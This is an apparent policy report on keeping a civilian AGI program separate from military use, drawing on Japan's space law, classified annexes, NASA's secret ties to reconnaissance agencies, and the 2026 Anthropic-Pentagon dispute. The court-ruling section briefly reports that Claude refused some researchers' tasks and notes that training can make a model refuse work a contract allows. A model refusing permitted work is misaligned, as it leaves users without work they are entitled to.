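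That timing suggests that industry put the law on the agenda. Manufacturers were open about their interest. In March 2008 a machinery industry federation and the Japan Forum for Strategic Studies published a study of how revising the peaceful-use principle would affect makers of defense equipment. The astrophysicist Ikeuchi told Japan Press Weekly that companies lobbied for military space work because civilian projects did not earn them enough. He opposed the change, and his account of the companies' motives is harsher than their own, but Aoki also lists industry among the bill's aims. The commercial and security explanations overlap, because Keidanren itself cited missiles, terrorism and disasters in its arguments. The security threat also made it easy for legislators to vote for the law that business wanted.

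The alliance with the United States first reinforced the peaceful-use rule, through American conditions on rocket technology in 1969, and later helped weaken it. In 1985 an American satellite prompted the first exception, and by the 2000s cooperation on missile defense gave Japan another reason to want military sensors in orbit. There is less direct evidence that the alliance drove the 2008 law.

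Before 2008, governments could get around the rule by reinterpreting it because it was a resolution, not a general statute. If a general statute had barred the Self-Defense Forces from using satellites, the cabinet would have had to ask the Diet to amend it in 1985 and again in 1998. A statute would not have saved the rule in 2008, because the parties that passed the new law had the votes to repeal an old one. But it would have forced an open debate some twenty years earlier, when the opposition might have won concessions.

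An AGI charter that binds only the lead agency would have the same gap as the NASDA law. To close it, the legislature would also have to bar defense agencies from taking or using the program's systems without legislative consent.

### What the rule achieved

The rule kept reconnaissance satellites out of Japan's program for 34 years and shaped what engineers built. RIPS (2018), a Tokyo security institute, describes a program that aimed to catch up with US and European technology. Even its communications and weather satellites were built mainly in pursuit of technical excellence, and many politicians valued space for national prestige.

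Engineers also gave up work that the law did not clearly forbid. Nakano describes an unwritten rule against research on bringing objects back from orbit, because the same technology could help build an intercontinental missile, so Japanese researchers could carry out semiconductor experiments in orbit but could not retrieve the products. Japan also declined to export its LE-5 rocket engine to an American manufacturer that planned to use it to launch GPS satellites. The Pentagon operates GPS, but the system already had civilian uses, and Japanese shops were selling car navigation systems at the time.

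These cases suggest that engineers and officials in the civilian program applied the rule strictly to their own work, but that the rule was much weaker against a cabinet that wanted an exception. Under a similar rule, an AGI program's staff might turn down harmless projects while the government arranged a military exception for the most important one.

The rule's effects also continued for a while after its reversal. A 2009 draft plan called for a fourth information-gathering satellite and sensors for missile warning, according to The Japan Times' *Basic plan on space* (2009). But in 2013, NPI commented that the government's plans gave little attention to defense, perhaps because the Self-Defense Forces had little money to try new uses of space. The first communications satellite built for the forces did not reach orbit until January 2017.

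### Military space work and JAXA today

Japan has since dropped that hesitation. Pacific Forum (2019) already described a full national space policy that included military use. The government gave space a prominent place in its National Security Strategy of December 2022, then adopted its first Space Security Initiative in June 2023 and revised the basic space plan. SJAC (2024), the aerospace industry association, describes both. The initiative calls for Japan to drastically expand its use of space systems for security and to keep its own use of space safe and stable. The revised plan sets policy for ten years.

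JAXA takes part in this defense work. In March 2023 its new H3 rocket failed, destroying an Earth observation satellite that also carried a Defense Ministry sensor for detecting missile launches. In November 2024 another H3 launched a defense communications satellite. Three JAXA specialists also helped write a government study by Suzuki, Ishizawa and colleagues on space after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The study covers security uses of satellites, surveillance of the seas and the American reconnaissance agencies.

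Some academics still object. In 2019 a group opposed to military research protested after JAXA showed a full-size model of its asteroid probe Hayabusa 2 at an arms exhibition near Tokyo, Japan Press Weekly reported. Japan Press Weekly (2014) also blamed the 2008 law for early budget cuts to Hayabusa 2, arguing that the government now put security ahead of research. The evidence for that is thin, since space missions lose funding for many reasons and Hayabusa 2 still launched.

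JAXA's charter gives its researchers little basis for refusing defense work. Before 2012 they could point to the word "only" in Article 4. Now they would have to argue that a project violates a space treaty or the constitution, and the cabinet that commissions the work will already have decided that it doesn't.

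## Classified annexes and secret compartments in a civilian program

Unlike JAXA's researchers, staff in an American AGI program might be unable to read the rules they work under, because Congress and presidents often attach secret supplements, called classified annexes, to public laws and orders.

In *Classified Legislation*, Rudesill (2016) traces Congress's modern use of classified annexes to the 1970s, when investigations of intelligence abuses convinced many legislators that confidential letters to the agencies gave them too little control. Congress now attaches annexes to the three annual acts that authorize intelligence, authorize defense and fund the Defense Department. The annexes contain tables of funding and staff, and instructions about particular programs. Rudesill counted 124 provisions over 36 years that appear to give such documents legal force. As of 2016, nobody had published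 an annex, even with parts blacked out. The committees let members of Congress read the annexes in a secure room, but few do.

An annex to a law isn't binding by itself, because Congress and the President enact only the bill. Congress gets around this with a sentence in the public law. The annual intelligence act, for example, usually provides that the authorized amounts are those in a classified schedule. Robert Litt, then the top lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence, argued in a letter printed in the Federation of American Scientists' *ODNI* that only this schedule is law and that the rest of the annex has no more force than a committee report. A congressional staff member agreed with him on the law but told the Federation that agencies do follow the rest. They have a reason to, since they need the same committees' support the next year.

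An annex can affect which agency runs a program. In one of the few publicly known cases, Senator Dianne Feinstein used an annex to help keep a drone campaign at the CIA when the administration planned to move it to the Pentagon, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

A classified annex to a presidential directive needs no special wording in a statute, because a president can give agencies lawful orders in secret as well as in public.

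### Three places to put the secret

| Design | What is secret | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Annex to a public law or directive | Some of the rules | The public text, which usually mentions the annex |
| Compartment inside the civilian agency | Some of the work, known only to staff cleared for it | The agency, and perhaps a harmless project name |
| Separate secret agency that draws on the civilian one | The other agency's work, and possibly its existence | The civilian agency's public projects |

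A compartment is a category of secrets with its own list of approved people, so a top secret clearance alone doesn't give access to it. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which puts weapons designers and civilian scientists on one platform, would need compartments for its classified work.

The best example of a separate secret agency is the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), a partnership between the Defense Department and the CIA that runs American spy satellites. The government set it up in 1961 and, by the NRO's account, did not acknowledge it until 1992. Most members of Congress did not know about the office for its first three decades, according to an illustrated history by the NRO (2024), so they could hardly have set terms for its dealings with NASA.

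### The arguments for and against an annex

The main argument for an annex is that it confines military work to a specific list of jobs. Some military requests to an AGI program would be both legitimate and secret, such as finding flaws in a particular missile warning system. An annex could list those jobs and the staff and machines assigned to them. Everything else would stay open, and an auditor could treat any secret job missing from the list as a violation. Without an annex, officials might make private arrangements or classify the whole program. Rudesill sees no obvious alternative if Congress is to control secret activities by law.

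The main argument against classified annexes and secret compartments is that outsiders cannot tell whether the public limits still hold. Suppose a charter bans "work on weapons targeting", and a secret annex defines targeting as the final decision to fire. The program could then rank targets for an air force while its director truthfully told the public that the program obeyed the charter.

To prevent this, Rudesill proposes that secret law should not give the government more power than people would expect from reading the public law. A founding statute could apply this rule by letting the annex list activities within the charter's limits but not redefine the charter's terms or create exceptions. But only people with clearances could check whether the annex complied. This is a bigger problem for a firewall than for an intelligence budget, because much of a firewall's value lies in reassuring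 outsiders, including foreign governments and scientists deciding whether to join.

### How a compartment could spread

Suppose a civilian program with 1,000 technical staff creates a compartment of 30 people to adapt its model for an intelligence agency.

At first, some of the program's specialists work in the compartment part-time. They get clearances and can no longer discuss part of their work with colleagues. Their managers and the engineers who maintain their machines then need clearances too. Foreign nationals, who generally cannot get American clearances, lose access to some meetings and then to some jobs.

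Suppose a cleared engineer finds a way to make the model answer faster. Hospitals would benefit too, but adding the improvement to the shared code might reveal what the intelligence agency can do. If the program keeps the improvement secret, it has to maintain two versions of its software. If it adds the improvement to the shared version, security officials have a reason to classify that part and review later changes to it, and some civilian engineers then need clearances to repair their own code.

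In the last step, the intelligence agency says its computing jobs are urgent and asks for priority in the queue. Even a limit of 10% of the year's computing equals the whole data center for 36 days. If the agency can choose the days, it can interrupt a civilian training run at any point, and the civilian managers may not be allowed to know why.

### NASA and the reconnaissance agencies

Congress founded NASA as a civilian agency, but it had secret dealings with the CIA and the NRO. In September 1958, the CIA offered NASA's leaders intelligence on the Soviet space program, before the agency had formally opened. NASA later sought cameras from the secret reconnaissance program because it needed sharp photographs of the Moon to choose Apollo landing sites. *NASA's Secret Relationships* (David, 2015) describes the secret agreement of August 1963 that let NASA acquire them. An annex to the agreement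 set the classification of about 40 types of information. Within a year, the security agencies feared that NASA could not keep the secret if it contracted for the hardware itself, so the NRO arranged to supply it.

The camera on NASA's Lunar Orbiter spacecraft came from a canceled spy satellite called SAMOS. *SAMOS to the Moon*, an NRO history by Hall, reports that many people at NASA and the NRO never learned of the transfer. Hall is unsure whether even the NASA board that chose the winning bid knew of the NRO's connection. The compartment worked, in that NASA got proven technology and had the photographs it needed after three of the five flights.

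NASA also had to restrict its own work, because the security agencies worried that civilian pictures of the Earth would reveal what spy satellites could do, or provoke the Soviet Union into opposing observation from space. In August 1965 NASA agreed to limit its Earth-imaging sensors to a resolution of about 20 meters from low orbit. The NRO's *Fact Book for Ad Hoc Committee Activities* (1966) gives the criterion as an angular resolution of 0.1 milliradian, or 20 meters from an altitude of 200 kilometers. NASA had to tell the NRO whenever it paid a university or company to study, design or build a sharper sensor for use in orbit. Three NASA officials received clearances so that they could watch for such projects.

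By May 1966 the Defense Department considered this inadequate. Nine months earlier it had been concerned with the building of sensors, but its list of concerns in the NRO file now included NASA's symposia and requests for proposals, because these had led to open discussion of what satellites could see. The department also wanted the NRO to manage all government-sponsored work on reconnaissance sensors.

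David shows that the restrictions kept growing. From December 1965 the intelligence agencies reviewed all astronaut photographs before release, and from 1968 they also reviewed planned photographic experiments before each mission. Both reviews lasted until 1975. By 1969 a joint committee was checking both papers for a United Nations conference and the technology of astronomical satellites.

This secrecy spread mainly because NASA's civilian sensors resembled secret ones, not because of shared staff. An AGI program would face the same pressure even if it did no military work, because its published research could reveal what a classified version of the same model can do. A charter ban on military work would not help, since the security agencies would be asking the program to withhold civilian work.

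NASA also shared people and facilities. From 1964, two of its engineers worked full-time at the CIA's center for analyzing foreign missiles and spacecraft. From 1963 into the 1980s, engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center built models of Soviet aircraft and missiles, often from secret photographs, and tested them in the wind tunnels there.

The most embarrassing arrangement was the use of NASA as cover for the U-2 spy plane. A 1955 report to Eisenhower described the plane in a classified annex and apparently left it out of the main text, according to Day. Hugh Dryden, who ran NASA's predecessor, helped the CIA present the U-2 as a weather research aircraft, and NASA took over the cover story in 1958. The story collapsed when the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 in May 1960. In 1962 Dryden, by then NASA's deputy administrator, advised the CIA on a cover story for the plane's successor, though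 NASA no longer played a public part.

An AGI program would also make good cover for military work, because a military data center looks much like a civilian one. If a single lie were exposed, other countries could stop believing anything the program said, including true statements about who uses the model.

The nearest NASA equivalent of a computing queue was the Space Shuttle's flight schedule. In the early 1970s NASA designed a larger Shuttle than it needed in order to win the Defense Department's support. A presidential directive of May 1978 gave national security missions priority, and by 1992 the Shuttle had flown ten missions dedicated to classified payloads. The Defense Department paid for none of the orbiters. This priority came from a political bargain, not the gradual spread of secrecy, so the case supports only part of the hypothetical sequence. It also suggests a quicker route,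 in which a civilian program short of political support offers the military priority at the start.

NASA sometimes refused military demands. It stayed out of a joint program to measure the Earth's shape until the Defense Department, under pressure from NASA and many civilian scientists, agreed to leave most of the data unclassified. The scientists could support NASA because they knew about the program and wanted its data, but outsiders could not do the same for a project hidden in a compartment. In the 1970s NASA refused to encrypt radar measurements of the oceans that might have helped Soviet missile submarines, although it restricted the release of data from some areas. President Carter ordered the release of all the data in 1977, after new Pentagon officials decided it would not help the Soviets.

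### The annex to the 2024 AI memorandum

President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, had a classified annex. In the public text, the White House (2024) says only that the annex covers additional sensitive issues, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI.

That annex is almost certainly no longer in force. In June 2026 a memorandum from President Trump rescinded and replaced NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It did not mention the annex, but an annex would have little standing after the President revoked the document it belonged to. Some of the old annex's contents could survive in agencies' own secret rules, or in the new annex that Trump ordered to be written within 90 days.

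The new annex was due by 3 September 2026, but the White House does not appear to have announced it, so outsiders cannot tell whether it exists or what it requires. The June memorandum directs the Secretary of Energy as well as defense and intelligence officials, so its annex could assign secret work to a civilian department without changing that department's public mandate.

### Safeguards and their gaps

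A founding law could cap the size of the secret part, for example at 5% of staff and computing time. That would slow the kind of growth described above, but a computing cap would not stop transfers of model weights, which use almost no computing time, or fine-tuning, which uses little. A staff cap would not have prevented most of what happened at NASA, where three cleared officials helped enforce limits on the agency's whole Earth-imaging program. Limiting the annex's length would achieve even less, since one sentence could order the program to hand over every model it trains.

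The program could also publish the total cost of its classified work each year. A sudden increase would alert legislators and journalists, but the total would not show what the money bought. It would also leave out help that never passes through the program's budget, such as equipment the military supplies directly, as the NRO did for NASA. Priority in the queue might not appear either, because the burden falls on the civilian users who have to wait.

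Cleared outside reviewers could compare the annex with the charter, which nobody else outside the government could do. Rudesill recommends review within each branch of government, so that no agency or branch can make secret law alone. Reviewers would still miss any compartment that officials did not tell them about, and they could not publish the details of a violation. Their independence and their right to see the documents would also matter. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* notes that the Supreme Court has described courts as reluctant to intervene in national security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". A statutory right of access would therefore be safer than a president's promise, though not completely safe. President George W. Bush objected to parts of a 2004 intelligence law because he thought they interfered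 with his control over classified information.

Expiry dates would force officials to justify an annex before renewing it. Rudesill proposes default dates both for ending secret laws and for declassifying them. Officials could get around an end date by moving the material under a new label. NASA and the NRO ran a compartment called UPWARD for a backup lunar camera project and canceled the project in 1967. The NRO's *Project Upward Index Declassified Documents* shows that the NRO planned to close the compartment in March 1970 and move the remaining material into the one for its GAMBIT spy satellites.

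Declassification dates would help historians more than legislators unless they came soon. Richelson found in *Lifting the Veil* that the NRO declassified its satellite programs two to four decades after they ended. Even after declassification, officials can withhold text they had previously released. When the website The Black Vault asked for a fuller copy of the 1963 agreement on NASA's cameras, the government blacked out more of it than before, according to the site's *DoD/CIA-NASA Agreement on NASA Reconnaissance Programs, 28 August 1963*. Even if an AGI program's annex expired after only three years, the military would still have any weights it had received in the meantime.

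## Agreements that set the terms of military use

A civilian program that keeps its weights and offers the military hosted access still needs a use agreement to set the terms in writing.

### What an agreement has to settle

| Term | What it should settle | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted and barred uses | Which tasks the military may give the model, with rulings on borderline cases | Each side reads general words its own way |
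| Interpretation | Who decides whether a new task is allowed, and how quickly | Whoever runs the operation decides |
| Logging | What the operator records, for how long, and who can read it | Nobody can prove a breach |
| Audit | Who compares the records with the permitted uses, and who receives the findings | The records sit unread |
| Priority in a shortage | How much computing the military gets, and when it can claim more | Urgent military jobs push out civilian ones |
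| Suspension | Who can cut off an account, on what evidence and after what warning | The operator has to ignore a breach or end the whole service |
| Termination | An end date, a notice period, and the fate of stored data and fine-tuned versions | Temporary access becomes permanent |

Deciding who interprets the agreement is probably the hardest of these problems. Suppose an agreement bars "autonomous weapons", and an air-defense unit connects the model to a gun. The model picks out incoming drones, and an officer has four seconds to cancel each shot. The program's lawyers could call this autonomous because nobody can check a target in four seconds. The air force could reply that a human can always stop the gun. If the air force has the final say, the ban will rarely stop anything it wants to do, but if the program has it, an officer under attack has to wait for a lawyer. A joint panel could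 rule on classes of use in advance, and the agreement could list a few emergencies in which the officer may act first and report within 48 hours.

Priority is easier to specify because it can be stated in numbers. A yearly allowance also needs a daily ceiling, or the military could claim all of it at once. If the military could use no more than 25% of the machines on any day, an allowance of 10% of the year's computing would last at least 146 days, and civilians would always have at least three quarters of the machines.

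To be believable, a suspension clause needs to include limited measures that the program could carry out, such as blocking one kind of request or one unit's account. Cutting off every military account during a war could get people killed, so a director would hesitate to do it, and the military would know that.

### Two departments under one President

A company can sue in the Court of Federal Claims if it thinks the government has broken a contract, but the Energy Department would struggle to get into any court if it thought the Pentagon had broken a use agreement. Federal courts decide disputes between genuine opponents, and both departments belong to the executive branch and answer to the President. The Justice Department would normally represent both. A 1979 executive order from President Carter also requires agencies whose heads serve at the President's pleasure to bring their legal disputes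 with each other to the Attorney General before going to court. The President could end the dispute at any point by taking one side or by telling both departments to rewrite the agreement.

Courts occasionally hear disputes within the executive branch. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court let a special prosecutor demand tapes from the President. But a regulation had given that prosecutor independence and the express power to contest the President's claims of privilege, and an ordinary department has neither.

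Congress could strengthen a use agreement by passing an appropriations act that forbids spending on any military use outside the agreement. Officials who spent the money anyway would risk violating the Antideficiency Act, which carries criminal penalties, though prosecutions under it are practically unknown. More realistically, government auditors could investigate and report to Congress without waiting for one department to sue another.

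### The Gemini agreement of 1963

NASA and the Defense Department agreed on terms for military use of Gemini, the two-person spacecraft in which NASA practiced for the moon landings. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had wanted to move the program to his department. Day describes McNamara's wider effort to remove duplication between civilian and military space projects, and says it had only limited success.

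In January 1963 McNamara and NASA's Administrator, James Webb, signed a compromise. NASA conceded a joint Gemini Program Planning Board, through which the Defense Department could place military experiments on the flights. The two men also agreed that neither agency would start a major new crewed program in Earth orbit without the other's consent. NASA continued to manage Gemini, and the board had only an advisory role.

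NASA bargained from a strong position because President Kennedy had promised a moon landing, Gemini was practice for it, and changing Gemini's management would have put the schedule at risk. The director of an AGI program could not count on the President's main goal being civilian.

The agreement depended on its two signers and on Kennedy. Day observes that political appointees at the Defense Department come and go, while military officers have to live with the appointees' decisions for years and may come to resent them. An agreement is therefore more likely to last if the officers who must work under it can accept it too. Day also finds a "remarkable degree" of cooperation between NASA and the military at the working level, even when their leaders were competing.

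A planning board suited the Gemini space program because a spacecraft has room for only a few experiments, so the board could discuss each one. A board could review large fine-tuning jobs the same way, but it could not review every query to a hosted model.

### Paid work at the Energy Department's laboratories

The Energy Department's laboratories do outside jobs, including those requested by other agencies, under a routine procedure called Strategic Partnership Projects, formerly "Work for Others". The customer describes the job and pays its full cost, normally in advance. Before the laboratory starts, the department checks that the work fits the laboratory's mission, will not delay the department's own programs and does not compete directly with private companies.

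The checks do not cover whether the work is military, and the Defense Department is a major customer. An AGI program could copy the procedure and add a check for military work. It would also need a cap on defense income, because a laboratory that depends on a customer's money for salaries will find it hard to turn that customer down.

### Anthropic's two limits

The clearest recent test of use limits involved a private supplier, Anthropic. American defense and intelligence agencies began using its model, Claude, in 2024, and from March 2025 the Defense Department had a dedicated version called Claude Gov. The terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

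The terms clearly named the barred uses but gave Anthropic almost no way to learn of a breach. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, explains that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits and could not see how the department used the model. Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores.

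In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department of War discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but not these two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in a memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. He instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all the department's AI service contracts. In the heading above this instruction, he rejected "utopian idealism" in favor of "hard-nosed realism".

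### What each side argued

Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, objected to terms that would constrain the armed forces beyond what the law requires. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He regarded this as a demand for an approval role in operations. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department's other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over it. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier of critical AI makes operations uncertain when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

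Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limit on lethal autonomous warfare because he thought Claude could not yet conduct it reliably and mistakes could be very grave. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the department makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier.

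The reliability argument is easier to defend because it resembles an aircraft manufacturer stating a maximum load, which doesn't give the manufacturer a veto over the air force. The surveillance argument is about what the law should be, and the department fairly argued that elected officials should decide that. Its worry about having to telephone the supplier is also serious, since a commander in battle cannot wait for an answer. But the call came up as part of Anthropic's offer to allow exceptions, and Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in operational decisions.

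### The measures against the company

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

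Civilian agencies were also affected. The Treasury and the State Department cut ties with Anthropic, and the Energy Department's nuclear weapons branch told its teams to pause work that used Claude. The blog Notice & Comment points out that the Defense Department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

Hegseth formally designated the company on 3 March under two separate laws. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

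In court, the government backed away from Hegseth's announcement. The Justice Department conceded that military contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

### Two courts and two answers

The two designations went to different courts. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March while her case continued. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. The courts also reached opposite results in their final rulings.

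| | District court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the department acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Procedures the department skipped | Made the designation unlawful | Harmless error |
| Result | Designation set aside, permanent injunction | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

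Lin thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with its fears about Anthropic. The department had given Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security only days before he called it a danger. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already running on military systems. Lin protected Anthropic from punishment but left the department free to choose another supplier instead of accepting the company's terms.

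The D.C. Circuit asked only whether the Secretary's judgment was reasonable. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that it was enough that Anthropic's way of training Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company could not access or change the model afterwards. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would breach its terms. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

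Lin's account makes this evidence look weak. The refusals she describes occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to resolve them. She also treats as undisputed that Amodei told the department he did not object to the one operation that an Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned. Still, the majority identified a real problem. A model's training can make it refuse a task that the contract allows, and testing before deployment may not reveal every case.

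The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A supplier that wants use limits must now consider that it could lose both the contract and its business with other military contractors.

Both rulings stood in late November. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors to cover any government contractor (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, relaying a Reuters report). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings for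 the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The department had meanwhile planned to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". In the same interview, which Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes, he complained that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Those prohibitions go well beyond the two limits in the court record, and he may have meant the company's commercial terms. The government has not avoided Anthropic altogether. Lin cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos,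 the company's model for finding software flaws.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. The company says its contracts forbid using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Pentagon accepted this list even though it is longer than Anthropic's.

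The contract wording explains much of the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. The language that OpenAI published in February lets the department use its models for all lawful purposes, and forbids using them to direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy already requires human control. The department can change that limit by changing its own policy. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold regardless of department policy. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

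OpenAI's wording is weaker than Anthropic's, but the filters on OpenAI's cloud service might catch a prohibited use that Anthropic would never have known about.

While pressing Anthropic to give in, Hegseth told the company that the department's many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. If that is true, they presumably accepted the lawful-use clause without asking for similar limits.

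### What a state program could and could not copy

Anthropic could refuse the department's terms. It lost military business, but as of late November nobody had forced it to supply Claude on those terms. The head of a civilian agency has the right to refuse only unlawful orders, and a President can usually replace an official who refuses a lawful one. Anthropic won in California with free speech and due process claims, which an agency cannot bring against its own government. A use agreement between two departments would therefore protect a state program less than Anthropic's contract protected Anthropic.

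If Congress wrote a limit on military use into the AGI program's founding law, the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" would not cover the uses that law barred. This would also answer the complaint that unelected executives were setting limits for the armed forces. The administration could still interpret the limit narrowly, so the law would need to define terms such as "autonomous."

Technical limits belong in the use agreement rather than the statute. If tests show that a model is unreliable at choosing targets, the program should restrict that use in the agreement, include the test results, and lift the restriction when a later model passes. Of Amodei's two reasons, reliability would go in the agreement and surveillance in the statute.

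A threat to suspend access is also weaker when the military has alternatives. The Pentagon expected to replace Claude within about seven months because rival companies sold comparable models. If a state program were far ahead of every company, losing access would hurt the military much more, and the President would have a stronger reason to forbid the suspension. The founding law could require any order forbidding a suspension to be in writing and to reach the relevant committees of Congress within 48 hours. The military would keep its access, but Congress would learn of the dispute in time to act.

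## Joint civil-military programs: the NPOESS weather satellites

In a joint program, civilian and military agencies share the cost and management of one system that has to serve both. The military is a co-owner, rather than a customer of a civilian program as it is under a use agreement. The country pays for only one system, and the civilian side gets a vote on what the military receives. The United States tried this from 1994 to 2010 with the National Polar-orbiting Operational Environmental Satellite System (NPOESS), but gave up before launching any of its main satellites.

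### One system for three agencies

A weather satellite in polar orbit observes the whole Earth twice a day. Starting in the 1960s, the United States ran two fleets of these satellites. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Commerce Department's weather agency, used one for forecasts and climate research, and the Air Force used the other, the Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP), to support military operations. Lawrence and O'Connor (1998), in *Overview of the National Polar-Orbiting Operational Environmental Satellite System (NPOESS)*, count eight earlier attempts over twenty years to combine the two fleets.

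President Clinton ordered the merger on 5 May 1994, mainly to save money by having three satellites at a time do the work of four. Neither his directive nor the accompanying White House fact sheet, *Convergence of U.S. Polar Orbiting Operational Environmental Satellite Systems* (1994), gives a figure for the savings. The directive gave the military priority in wartime from the start. It required the United States to be able to withhold critical data from an enemy in a crisis or war while American and allied forces kept using it. Other users would get the data once it had lost its military value.

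| Agency | Main role | Share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| NOAA | Overall management and operation of the satellites; nominated the program director | Half |
| Defense Department, through the Air Force | Buying the satellites; nominated the deputy director | Half |
| NASA | New technology | Only its own technology projects |

The three agencies staffed a joint office, and an Executive Committee with one senior official from each agency supervised it. The program director reported to the committee through its Commerce Department member, so civilians formally led the program. But the directive had no rule for breaking a deadlock, and a 1995 agreement gave decisions on buying the satellites to a Defense Department official, who needed the other members' concurrence.

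### From $7 billion to $15 billion

The program first expected to spend about $6.5 billion over 24 years. By August 2002, when it awarded the main contract, the estimate had risen to $7 billion for six satellites and 13 types of instruments, plus a demonstration satellite to test the new sensors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits programs for Congress, described what happened next in *Polar-Orbiting Environmental Satellites* (2010).

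| Date of estimate | Total cost | Launch of demonstration satellite | Launch of first main satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | $7.0 billion | May 2006 | April 2009 |
| September 2004 | $8.1 billion | October 2006 | November 2009 |
| June 2006 | $12.5 billion | January 2010 | January 2013 |
| June 2009 | $14.95 billion | January 2011 | March 2014 |

The last two estimates cover only four main satellites. The cost per satellite therefore roughly tripled, from about $1.2 billion to $3.7 billion, although the later figures include more years of operation.

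Most of the early overrun came from one sensor, a visible and infrared camera called VIIRS. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Poor Management Oversight and Ineffective Incentives Leave NPOESS Program Well Over Budget* (2006) found that the program office had sent the Executive Committee detailed monthly reports on the sensor's rising costs and delays from December 2002, although members of Congress suspected it had hidden the trouble. The director maintained until March 2005 that he could solve the problems within his reserves and schedule, though by August 2004 the contractor had spent or committed 92% of its reserve. The committee met only twice between May 2003 and December 2004 to consider the program's status.

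NOAA's head replied that committee members had also commissioned studies and spoken privately with the contractor's executives. The Inspector General could identify few decisions that resulted. The contractor collected more than $123 million in incentive payments, 84% of the maximum. The program director, who had a stake in the program looking successful, set those payments.

In November 2005 the program's cost overrun passed 25%, which triggered the Nunn-McCurdy law on defense cost overruns. The Secretary of Defense then had to certify that the program was essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would provide equal military capability, and that the new cost estimate and management were sound. Civilian need for the satellites was not a criterion. Without the certification, the Defense Department would have had to withdraw, and the program would have lost half its funding.

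He certified a smaller program in June 2006, with the agreement of NOAA and NASA. It had four main satellites instead of six, and European satellites would cover one of the three orbits. The number of instruments fell from 13 to 9, and the number of data products fell from 55 to 39, including six of lower quality. The agencies put existing weather forecasting ahead of climate measurements, and canceled instruments for tracking sea level, airborne particles and the energy the Earth receives and gives off. After climate scientists objected, the committee approved plans in 2008 to restore some of these measurements.

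Costs and delays kept growing, and on 1 February 2010 the White House ended the joint purchase. The White House's *Restructuring the National Polar-orbiting Operational Environmental Satellite System* (2010) mainly blamed sharing the work among three agencies "of different size with divergent objectives and different acquisition procedures". NOAA and NASA took the afternoon orbit and the Defense Department took the morning one, but the agencies kept a shared ground system.

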